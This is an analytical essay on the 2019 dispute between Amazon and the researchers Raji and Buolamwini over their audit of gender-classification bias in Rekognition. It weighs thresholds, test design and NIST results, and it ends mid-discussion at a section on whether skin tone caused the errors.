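# The 2019 dispute over Buolamwini and Raji's audit of Amazon Rekognition

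## What did the audit test, and what did it find?

In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* that Amazon's Rekognition software misjudged the gender of 31.37% of the darker-skinned women in their test set and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon rejected the finding, first in Matt Wood's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* (2019), arguing that such tests misused the product. In April, dozens of AI researchers, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defended the study and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

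### Rekognition before the audit

Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, launched in late 2016. The software runs on AWS's servers. Customers' programs send it photographs through an application programming interface (API) and get results back. In its launch announcement, *Amazon Rekognition*, AWS suggested uses such as checking a face on a webcam against an employee's badge photo, visual surveillance, and billboards that collect demographic data about the people looking at them.

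The badge check and the billboard need different software. The billboard needs facial analysis, which estimates attributes of a face in an image, such as gender, age or a smile, without identifying the person. Gender classification is the facial-analysis task of labeling a face male or female. The badge check needs facial recognition, which compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, either one to one or by searching a database. Press reports often confuse the two, according to *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, which uses the term "facial characterization" for what AWS calls facial analysis. In *Facial Recognition Technologies*, Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020) also distinguish between what kind of face an image shows and whose face it is, but they use "facial recognition technologies" to cover both.

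Both kinds of answer come with a confidence score, which shows how sure the system is. For a label, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define the score as the probability, from 0 to 100, that the prediction is correct. For a face match, AWS also calls it a similarity score, because it reflects how alike two images are. So a 99 next to "female" measures something different from a 99 next to a match. In either case, a user can set a confidence threshold and discard every answer that scores below it.

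Police used Rekognition to identify people. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights group, published what it had learned from public-records requests. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, and the city of Orlando, Florida, became customers in 2017. Washington County built a database of at least 300,000 mugshots and a mobile app that let deputies search it. In Orlando, Amazon said, the system looked for "people of interest" in live footage from cameras around the city. Washington County paid $400 to load 305,000 booking photos and $6 a month after that, according to an email quoted in WHYY's *ACLU: Amazon shouldn't sell face-recognition tech to police*. The sheriff's spokesman said the office was not collecting faces in bulk. Its policy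 let officers in the field use the tool on suspects who could not or would not identify themselves, or when someone's life was in danger.

Wood, then AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, answered the criticism in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He wrote that nobody had reported any law-enforcement abuse of Rekognition, and that banning a promising technology because bad actors might one day misuse it was the wrong approach. The criticism continued. According to a timeline from the ACLU (2018), 19 investor groups and a number of Amazon's own employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in June 2018, objecting to sales to police.

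The ACLU then loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them with a photo of every sitting member of Congress, using Amazon's default match settings (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The test, which cost $12.33, returned false matches for 28 members. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

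Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of the default threshold, 80%. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) called that level acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying individuals, and said Amazon advised at least 95% for police work. A day later, Wood (2018) gave the figure as 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, and added that police almost always used the tool to narrow a field of candidates that humans then reviewed. Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported that the misidentifications fell to zero. The ACLU replied that a June 2017 blog post by Amazon and Washington County on how to search arrest photos had set the threshold at 85%. These claims are compatible, because the ACLU tested the default setting and Amazon tested a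 setting that it had not always recommended.

All of that concerned facial recognition. Raji and Buolamwini audited gender classification, with a method that Buolamwini had worked out the year before.

### *Gender Shades* and its test set

Buolamwini began the earlier project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, prompted, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, by her own struggles with face-detection systems. The published study, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, asked whether commercial gender classifiers work equally well on everyone. (Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the companies they tested.)

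They first needed new photographs, because the two existing collections they examined were mostly of lighter-skinned people. The share was 79.6% in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% in Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a system could fail on most of them and still get a good overall score.

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used parliamentarians because they are public figures whose governments post their photos under permissive licences. The choice of countries helped balance the set by gender and skin colour. All six ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations sit towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

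Each face then needed labels for gender and skin type. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance. They used only "male" and "female" because the commercial systems offered nothing else. A dermatologist assigned skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people of one race vary widely in colour and racial categories change from country to country. They called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". This coarse grouping reduces the effect of labelling errors, since anyone grading skin from a photo can easily be one type off, and most such errors leave a face in the same group.

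Combining the two labels gives four subgroups. The paper's percentages work out to 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The classifiers were between 87.9% and 93.7% accurate overall, but their accuracy varied widely by subgroup. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, while no company's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

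Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether photo quality could explain the errors. Nearly all the darker faces came from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, and the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. They therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, 346 darker faces and 91 lighter ones, all from one parliament with consistent lighting and pose. The pattern remained, with Microsoft's system mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that subset and nobody else. This is good evidence that photo quality is not the whole explanation. But, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, it does not show that skin colour itself causes the errors. Darker skin may be correlated with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender, such as hair, that the companies' training data lacked.

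### How the second audit worked

After *Gender Shades* tested companies' products for bias, Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know how this had affected the companies, in particular whether publicly naming a company with a biased product leads it to improve the product.

The three companies in the first audit received the paper in December 2017 with the company names removed, and the version with names became public in February 2018. The researchers kept the PPB images private throughout so that no company could train its system on them. All three companies then released new versions of their APIs, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

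Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on these three "target" companies to see what had changed, and added two "non-target" companies that the first audit had not covered. These were Kairos, a small facial-recognition firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Amazon, which they chose because of news that police were using Rekognition and that Amazon was promoting it to them.

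The re-test covered all five companies and took place on 21 August 2018. It was an external audit, meaning that the testers were independent of the companies, and it needed no inside access. The auditors sent each portrait to each company's public API, as any paying developer would, and recorded the gender it returned. They did not test any finished application, such as a sheriff's mugshot search. They reasoned that a developer who builds on a faulty API passes its faults on to the people who use the product.

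For each subgroup S they then computed an error rate:

err(S) = detected faces in S with the wrong gender label ÷ all detected faces in S

The error gap is the highest of a company's four subgroup error rates minus the lowest, in percentage points.

Two choices in that formula matter. First, it counts only detected faces, so the auditors left out any portrait in which a system found no face. Suppose a system detects 261 of the 271 darker-skinned women and mislabels 85 of them. Its error rate is 85 ÷ 261, or 32.6%, and the ten women whose faces it missed are left out of the calculation. If a product often failed to detect dark faces at all, the problem that led Buolamwini to this research, those failures would not raise its error rate.

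The auditors also chose not to apply a confidence threshold. They counted whichever label had the higher score as the system's answer, so a "male" result counted the same whether the system was barely leaning that way or nearly certain. How much this affected the figures became part of the dispute.

### The results

Amazon came last of the five and Kairos second to last.

| August 2018 | Overall error | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Error gap |
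|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% | 0.0% | 31.37 points |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% | 0.0% | 22.50 points |

Amazon's error rate of 31.37% on the 271 darker-skinned women in the test set comes to 85 faces. Since 85 out of 271 matches that rate to the second decimal, Rekognition probably detected all 271 faces, though 80 errors among 255 detected faces would give the same percentage. Random guessing between the two labels would get about 135 of the 271 wrong. The overall error rate of 8.66% is about 110 errors in 1,270 portraits. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the set but account for roughly 77% of Rekognition's mistakes, and the remaining 25 or so were on darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. A customer who saw only the overall figure would have learned that the product was right more than nine times in ten, but would not have known where the errors were.

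The target companies had moved a long way since the first audit.

| Error gap, in points | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer errors on darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points depending on the company. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero. No subgroup's error rate rose at any company, and overall error fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. IBM improved least and still mislabelled 16.97% of darker-skinned women.

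The Microsoft and Face++ figures are, to my mind, the most damaging part of the study for Amazon.

The error rates in the table come from the same portraits, tested on the same day, so neither the photographs nor the difficulty of the task can explain a rate of 31.37%. The table doesn't show whether Amazon and Kairos had been getting better or worse, because nobody had tested them on PPB in 2017. That also limits how much of the other companies' improvement can be credited to their having been named.

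The figures also apply only to the version of the software tested in August 2018. Amazon announced new versions of its face features that November in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018). When Raji and Buolamwini published in January 2019, customers were using software that the audit had not covered.

The 31.37% error rate measures how often Rekognition got gender wrong, not how often it mistook one person for another. The auditors never asked it whether two photographs showed the same person. When it labelled a Senegalese member of parliament "male", it did not confuse her with anyone. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often a search of Washington County's mugshots would have returned the wrong woman. That search depends on similarity scores between pairs of faces, which the audit did not collect.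 Amazon relied heavily on this difference between classifying gender and matching faces when it rejected the study.

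## Can a gender-classification test tell us anything about facial recognition?

Raji and Buolamwini's results became public on 24 January 2019, and Wood replied almost at once. He called the paper and the press coverage misleading, mainly because, he said, the audit had tested the wrong feature of Rekognition. Buolamwini answered him in a long post on Medium. On 7 February Michael Punke, Amazon Web Services' head of global public policy, wrote in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that none of the outside groups testing Rekognition for discrimination had used it properly, and that Amazon got better results when it repeated their tests correctly.

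The researchers' letter, *On Recent Research Auditing Commercial Facial Analysis Technology*, was published on Medium in late March, and the press reported it on 3 April. The signatories included Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who had been a principal scientist at AWS. Others worked at Google, Microsoft and Facebook, so some worked for Amazon's competitors. Timnit Gebru, by then at Google, was defending a method she had helped to create.

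Press reports differ on how many people signed the letter. The Star counted 26 on 3 April, while Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, published later that month, gives about 45. More researchers probably signed once the letter was in the news.

The signatories asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement because, as VentureBeat quotes them, "legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place". They also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves. Anandkumar told Quartz (*AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*) that the letter's technical content had persuaded her to sign, and that she wanted regulation that would not hold back research. The demand rests only partly on the audit, because someone who thought Rekognition equally accurate for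 everyone could still object to police using it without a law governing its use.

### Amazon's objection

Wood wrote that Rekognition's analysis and recognition features are "completely different" in how they work and in their training data. He said that customers mostly use facial analysis to search and organise photographs, and that it has no information about what makes a face unique. He also objected, with some justification, to the paper's wording, which referred to exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products" although the audit tested only gender classification.

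Gender classification and facial recognition work differently, as *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) explains. A gender classifier judges a single image, while a facial recognition matcher compares two. ArcFace, a widely used open-source matcher, turns each face into a list of 512 numbers and measures how far apart two lists are. A matcher can therefore make two kinds of error that a gender classifier cannot. It can treat two people as one (a false match, or false positive), or it can fail to recognize that two photographs show the same person (a false non-match, or false negative).

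The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the same objection, aimed mostly at journalists. In its *Note to Press*, ITIF conceded that some facial-analysis systems do worse on darker and female faces, but called facial analysis and facial recognition "as different as apple trees and apple sauce". The example is odd, because the quality of the sauce depends on the apples. ITIF added that police do not use this software to identify the gender of the people they meet, so the study had no direct bearing on law enforcement.

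The Security Industry Association (SIA), a trade group, later said much the same about *Gender Shades*. According to Biometric Update's *SIA blasts misrepresentation of facial recognition studies*, it complained that Buolamwini had not tested any matching algorithm and that the software she tested was obsolete. One of the SIA article's two writers was an executive at Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition.

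Wood also reported a test of facial recognition itself. Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, a collection of a million images, and found no false positives at a 99% confidence threshold. This is the right kind of test, but Wood left out most of the details needed to judge it.

He did not give the number of parliamentarians, their countries or their skin types. Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If Amazon used the same 1,270 portraits as the auditors, the true share of searches that return a false match could be as high as 0.24%, or 1.1% for the 271 darker-skinned women alone.

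He did not report false non-matches either. Raising the threshold removes false positives by rejecting more pairs, including genuine ones. A system that rejected every pair would also have no false positives.

The demographics of the million images also matter. Matchers mostly confuse people who are demographically alike, so *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) compared strangers only within the same demographic group. If MegaFace contains few dark-skinned women, the test included few people whom Rekognition was likely to confuse with a Senegalese member of parliament. Buolamwini similarly argued in her Medium post that nobody could tell whether the software was biased without a demographic breakdown of Amazon's test data, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations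 not followed*.

### Are the two tasks related?

The letter's signatories denied that facial recognition and facial analysis are completely different technologies. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reports that they described the two as directly or indirectly related, depending on how a company builds them, and said that machine-learning researchers consider recognition a type of facial analysis. They added that developers can train facial-analysis models on recognition datasets, and concluded that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other".

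Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, also told Congress that facial recognition is a subset of facial analysis. This does little to support Buolamwini and Raji's case, because it is a choice of definition, and Rekognition's matcher makes the same number of mistakes under any definition.

Shared training data is a much better argument for linking the two technologies. If a company's photo collection contains few darker-skinned women, every model the company trains on it will have few examples of them, whatever the model is for. The designs can overlap too. Qiu and colleagues built a gender classifier from a standard neural network with modifications taken from the ArcFace paper on facial recognition. The two technologies may still be completely different inside Rekognition, but Wood gave no details that would let an outsider check.

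Testing gender classification made errors easy to count, because the companies' systems offered only two answers. The worry was about recognition, but MIT News explained in 2018 that the same types of bias "probably" affected other tasks. There was already some direct evidence of bias in recognition. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues in which every face matcher tested had more difficulty with women, Black people and the young. They also cite an early 2019 study of eleven commercial systems in which darker skin was associated with lower similarity scores between photographs of the same person. These studies could support the argument that recognition software had demographic problems without relying on gender classification.

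Buolamwini's Medium reply included two arguments that don't depend on gender classification and facial recognition being related. One was that companies should check for harmful bias in every product that analyses faces, because a faulty gender classifier is a problem even if the face matcher sold alongside it is perfect. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how well the matcher works.

The other argument was that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. If a deputy limits a search to mugshots of women, the software excludes any woman it has labelled male before matching begins. At the audit's error rate, that would exclude nearly a third of the darker-skinned women. If the suspect is one of them, the search cannot find her, and any match it returns is the wrong person.

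ITIF would answer that police don't filter faces by gender. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. That is good evidence that police have had access to searches by attribute. But the tool was IBM's, and the example doesn't show that Washington County or Orlando ever filtered faces by Rekognition's gender labels.

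### Do the same faces cause both kinds of error?

Qiu and colleagues were the first to check whether the photographs that a gender classifier gets wrong are also harder for a face matcher to match correctly. They used 127,319 images of 26,401 African American and white men and women from MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style photographs. They ran the images through three gender classifiers, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, and two matchers, ArcFace and a commercial product that they could not name for licensing reasons.

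They first looked at pairs of different people. When the classifier had mislabelled only one of the two photographs, the pair tended to get a lower similarity score, so a false match was slightly less likely. This is possibly because faces that one program classifies as different genders are also rated less alike by another. When the classifier had mislabelled both photographs, the score tended to be higher and a false match more likely. But such pairs were rare. With Microsoft's classifier, they were less than 2% as common as pairs with one error.

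People whose gender was mislabelled in at least one photograph had lower similarity scores between their own photographs, so the matcher was more likely to fail to match them.

On this evidence, women the software labels "male" are a little less likely than other women to be mistaken for a stranger, and more likely to go unrecognised. That counts against the simplest reading of the audit, that the mislabelled women are most at risk of a false accusation.

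I would not push this too far, for two reasons. First, it is rare for both people in a pair to be mislabelled only when the classifier is fairly accurate. If it mislabels 31% of darker-skinned women, then nearly a third of the other darker-skinned women a mislabelled woman could be confused with are mislabelled too. Second, Qiu and colleagues compared photographs, whereas the letter's signatories were making a claim about products. They thought that a company whose gender classifier fails on some group may well have a matcher that fails on the same group. Testing that requires measuring matchers group by group.

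### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the best-known tests of facial recognition, did this on a large scale in December 2019. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) covers the agency's tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. According to *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* (Harwell, 2019), the agency used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, all from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases.

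In one-to-one matching, false-positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Women had more false positives than men. In one-to-many matching, the kind police use to search for a suspect, NIST found higher false-positive rates for African American women. It ran that test on 1.6 million mugshots from an FBI database (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

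A ratio of 100 can describe a small problem or a large one, depending on the rate it multiplies. Suppose a matcher wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search of Washington County's 300,000 mugshots would then return 0.3 false matches on average. At ten times that rate it would return 3, and at a hundred times, 30. (This assumes that every mugshot carries the same risk. In practice most of the risk comes from people who resemble the person in the search photo, so the real numbers would be lower.)

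These results fit the letter's argument fairly well. Recognition software often had demographic gaps, and African American women were among those worst affected, as darker-skinned women were in the audit. Algorithms developed in Asian countries had smaller gaps between white and Asian faces, which hints that training data matters, though NIST's investigators said they did not know what caused the gaps. But a test of gender classification on African and Nordic parliamentarians could not have revealed that Native Americans had the highest false-positive rate of any ethnic group, or that recognition software also did badly on children and the elderly.

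But the algorithms varied enormously. Some did not produce high false-positive rates for African American women in one-to-many searches, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association (2020) took this as the main lesson and wrote that facial recognition worked far better across racial groups than people had been led to believe. The association later said that the best algorithms had "undetectable" demographic differences and that, among the top 20 in NIST's continuing tests, accuracy for the worst-served group was 99.7% to 99.8% of the accuracy for the best-served group.

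That last figure sounds more impressive than it is. If a system is right 99.9% of the time for one group and 99.6% for another, the second accuracy rate is 99.7% of the first, but the second group's error rate is four times as high. Both error rates are still very low, and I think the SIA is right that the best systems are much better than the headlines suggested.

Buolamwini told Harwell that the NIST study was a "comprehensive rebuttal" to people who doubted algorithmic bias. NIST had a mixed view of her work. Its report credited the two MIT audits with providing a "cautionary tale" about uneven results, but also suggested that their way of measuring performance had confused the public, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

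Neither side could use the study to settle the argument about Rekognition, because Amazon had not submitted the product for testing. An industry-wide pattern is a good reason to test a particular product, but the algorithms varied so widely that Rekognition's matcher could have been among the best or the worst.

### Why Rekognition was missing

Amazon changed its explanation. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* quotes the first version of Wood's post, in which he wrote that NIST's procedure suited a "simple computer vision model", while Rekognition combined several models that could not be tested in isolation. On 1 February he revised the passage to say that Rekognition is a large system running on Amazon's servers and that nobody can download it for testing elsewhere. In both versions he welcomed working with NIST on a suitable test, and Punke supported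 independent tests of cloud software in a post a week later.

By December there was still no such test. Craig Watson, a manager at NIST, said that Amazon's cloud software didn't work with the agency's procedures and that NIST and Amazon were discussing how to test it in future. Patrick Grother, who led the study, told Harwell that other companies with cloud systems, including Microsoft, had managed to submit their algorithms, and that the test remained open to Amazon if it chose to participate.

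NIST tests standalone code that companies send in, so a cloud company has to package its algorithm separately, as Microsoft did. Amazon could fairly say that a packaged algorithm isn't exactly what its customers use. That would have been a reason to read the results with care, but Microsoft's participation suggests that the obstacle wasn't insurmountable.

There is no public sign that Amazon has since submitted Rekognition's matcher to NIST. Knott and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NIST still did not test cloud services directly, and that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first published assessment of how accurate commercial cloud services are at facial recognition. This does not prove that Amazon made no submission, since it could have sent NIST standalone code. NIST still publishes demographic results. Its *FRTE Demographics* (FRTE stands for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the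 programme's newer name) includes a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, that summarises how one-to-one algorithms' false-positive and false-negative rates vary by age, sex and race.

In October 2023, iBeta, a laboratory that NIST accredits, tested Rekognition's Face Liveness feature, which checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person or a fake such as a printed photograph (iBeta, 2023). The test is easy to mistake for a NIST evaluation, and it did not measure whether Rekognition can tell two people apart.

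### Outside tests of Rekognition's matcher

Other researchers have tested Amazon's face matcher independently of NIST. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) reports that it scored above 97.3% both at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person and at picking a person out of a set. Microsoft's system scored 93.3% and 82.9% on the same tasks, and did better on men than on women.

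Microsoft had done far better than Amazon in the 2018 audit of gender classification, so the ranking had reversed. The comparison is imperfect because the tests were about three years apart and used different photographs and software versions. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to use a company's gender-classification results to predict how its matcher will rank.

Knott and colleagues compared Rekognition with four other cloud services, using recent web photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes. Rekognition was one of the two most accurate overall, but its error rate was markedly higher for Asian women among the celebrities. The audit's test set of African and Nordic parliamentarians was not designed to examine that group. The finding is tentative because the celebrity list had only ten names in each demographic category and the pattern was different for the athletes. Knott and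 colleagues thought it prudent to assume that much of the bias lay in the test photographs.

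## Were the audit's numbers sound?

Amazon also objected to how Raji and Buolamwini measured gender classification. Wood wrote that they hadn't stated their confidence threshold, that they had tested outdated software, and that Amazon could not reproduce their results.

### Confidence thresholds

The auditors had not applied a threshold. Wood said he didn't know what threshold they had used and that the results were "much different" at the recommended level.

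A confidence threshold can greatly change an error rate. In an invented example, a system labels 100 women and gets 30 wrong. Its user then discards every answer that scores below 99%, leaving 60 answers, of which 3 are wrong. The reported error rate falls from 30% to 5%, although the software is the same. But 40 women now have no label, and the number labelled correctly has dropped from 70 to 57. That may suit someone searching a photo library, but a shop counting its female customers would miss many of them.

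Something like this happened with IBM. When IBM ran its own version of the first audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, who were still its worst-served group. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in August 2018. They looked into the difference and found that IBM had counted only answers above 99% confidence. IBM had also assembled its own photographs, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. (ITIF cited the same two figures but attributed the 16.97% to the first audit, which had actually found 34.7%.)

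A threshold can also affect some groups much more than others. In the first audit, Buolamwini and Gebru plotted IBM's confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned men and women but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would therefore have discarded far more answers about darker-skinned women. A company that reports error rates only for answers above a threshold should also report how many people in each group got no answer.

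Buolamwini said that the system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score and that many users keep the default settings, according to Biometric Update.

Wood was right that thresholds matter, and Raji and Buolamwini agreed that future audits should take them into account. But the lack of a threshold doesn't explain why Rekognition did so much worse than Microsoft's system, which the auditors also tested without one. In the first audit, Microsoft and Face++ returned a label with no score attached, so the auditors could not have applied a threshold to every company's system.

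The 99% confidence threshold that Wood and Punke both recommended was also for a different task, police use of facial recognition to identify people, and neither gave a figure for gender labels. Wood wrote that people searching a photo catalogue often accept lower confidence to get more results.

Amazon's best-known police customer, the Washington County sheriff's office, did not follow the recommendation anyway. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson told Gizmodo, as Biometric Update reported. The office later clarified that it used Rekognition only for leads and that officers made the decisions. Chris Adzima, an analyst there, argued that human review kept any bias in the software from affecting what officers did, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Review helps officers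 reject wrong matches, but it doesn't help them find someone the software left off the list.

The Washington County sheriff's office was matching faces, so its use of Rekognition does not affect the 31.37% figure. But it weakens Amazon's complaint that outsiders had tested Rekognition with the wrong settings. The letter's signatories cited the county when they argued that researchers should test systems under real-world conditions.

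### The November update and Amazon's own test

Wood was also right that the audit predated the November 2018 update, which he called a significant set of improvements.

Both sides' results could therefore be true, because Rekognition could have mislabelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women in August and hardly any by January. Wood also said that the low accuracy in the paper did not match Amazon's own extensive testing, but he published no error rates for the August version.

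Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. Wood had written that AWS makes improvements available in all regions once it has validated them, but that doesn't show how many customers had switched.

Amazon's main evidence for the new version was a test on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. Wood reported no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of gender classification.

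The test was large enough to easily detect a gap like the one in the audit, if its photographs were similar to the audit's. With 1,000 people in each group, even the difference between a 1% and a 3% error rate would be statistically significant.

But Wood did not say where the photographs came from, who had assigned the ethnic labels, or what the error rates were. He gave no separate result for African American women, the group closest to the one in dispute. He also did not state a confidence threshold for this test, although he had just criticised the auditors for not stating theirs.

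The letter's signatories also objected that Amazon had sorted people by ethnicity, while the audit sorted them by skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru call ethnicity "an unstable predictor of skin type" on their project's website. A sample of mostly light-skinned African Americans would be a poor test of how Rekognition handles the darkest faces. This matters because error rates also varied among darker-skinned women. In the first audit, the error rate reached 47% for one skin type, according to Buolamwini's testimony to Congress.

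This is a good reason not to treat Amazon's test as a repeat of the audit, but it probably can't explain such different results by itself. If only half of the African American women in Amazon's sample had darker skin, and Rekognition mislabelled 31% of those, the error rate for the whole group would still be above 15%. More likely, the new version was better, the photographs were easier, or a threshold had removed many of the errors. Outsiders can't tell which from Wood's description.

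### Could Amazon have repeated the audit?

Punke wrote that the outside groups testing Rekognition "have refused to make their training data and testing parameters publicly available" (AWS). Raji and Buolamwini had no training data to release, since they tested other people's models and didn't train one. Amazon would instead have needed the test set, PPB.

The signatories replied that the *Gender Shades* website offered the data under a licence. Companies that could not license it, including IBM and Microsoft, had followed the paper's instructions and got comparable results, according to Biometric Update. The instructions were fairly complete, and the portraits were on government websites.

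PPB was not freely available. The researchers had withheld the images from companies between the two audits, and IBM and Microsoft could not accept the dataset's licence. A later page from the Algorithmic Justice League, the organisation Buolamwini founded, invites readers to sign up to hear when the dataset is available. So Punke had some reason to complain about access to the photographs, but he was wrong to suggest that the method was secret.

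Four researchers affiliated with AWS, two of them jointly with MIT or Caltech, later made their own copy of the test set, PPB. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), they used it to test two gender classifiers they had trained on public data. Both classifiers did significantly worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. This confirms the general pattern but not Rekognition's 31.37%, because they did not test Rekognition.

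The two sides also gave different accounts of their contact. Wood said the researchers had neither acknowledged nor accepted Amazon's direct offers to discuss the results and collaborate. Insurance Journal reported that Buolamwini had emailed Bezos in the summer of 2018. It also quoted IBM's Ruchir Puri as saying he answered an email from her "pretty much right away". Both accounts may be accurate, since Wood didn't say when Amazon made its offers or to whom.

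### How far does 31.37% generalise?

Amazon did not press some of the audit's other limits, such as the size of its sample. If Rekognition mislabelled 85 of 271 darker-skinned women, a 95% confidence interval (by the Wilson method) for its error rate on similar photographs runs from about 26% to 37%. The sample was therefore too small to justify the two decimal places in "31.37%".

The main finding easily holds despite this uncertainty. Amazon made no errors on the 385 faces of lighter-skinned men, so the upper end of that interval is about 1%. IBM's error rate of 16.97% for darker-skinned women has an interval of about 13% to 22%, which is entirely below Amazon's. It is less certain that Amazon did worse than Kairos, because Kairos's interval of 18% to 28% overlaps with Amazon's.

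The interval accounts only for chance, and the women in PPB were not a random sample of darker-skinned women. The paper's percentages imply that about 154 of the 271 were South African, 64 were Senegalese, 45 were Rwandan, and about eight sat in Nordic parliaments. All were politicians, and most were middle-aged. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that PPB's Africans and Scandinavians don't represent Black and white Americans, who would have been a more relevant population for a US sheriff's office.

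The portraits were posed, with steady lighting and neutral or smiling faces. This probably lowered the companies' error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru called the sample "optimistic" and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

Using only two gender labels, male and female, also limited the audit. It could not measure how the software treats people who are neither, since either answer would be wrong. Wrong labels in the test set are unlikely to explain 85 errors, though, because names and titles are a fairly reliable guide to how a member of parliament presents in public. The companies didn't say whether their software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex.

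Finally, the companies named in the first audit may have tuned their software to PPB. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this risk, since the first paper contained enough information to rebuild the test set. Puri said that IBM's new model was not specifically a response to the paper, but that IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, "including her benchmark" (MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*). If Microsoft and Face++ did the same, their low error rates on PPB may overstate how well their software worked on other images. That would make the comparison unfair to Amazon, but it would not change Amazon's own error rate. IBM's system still mislabelled 16.97% of the darker-skinned women, so if IBM did tune it to PPB, the tuning did not work very well.

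### Was skin tone the cause?

*Gender Shades* had left open whether the errors came from skin colour itself or from a trait correlated with it, such as facial geometry or hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues set out to distinguish between these explanations.

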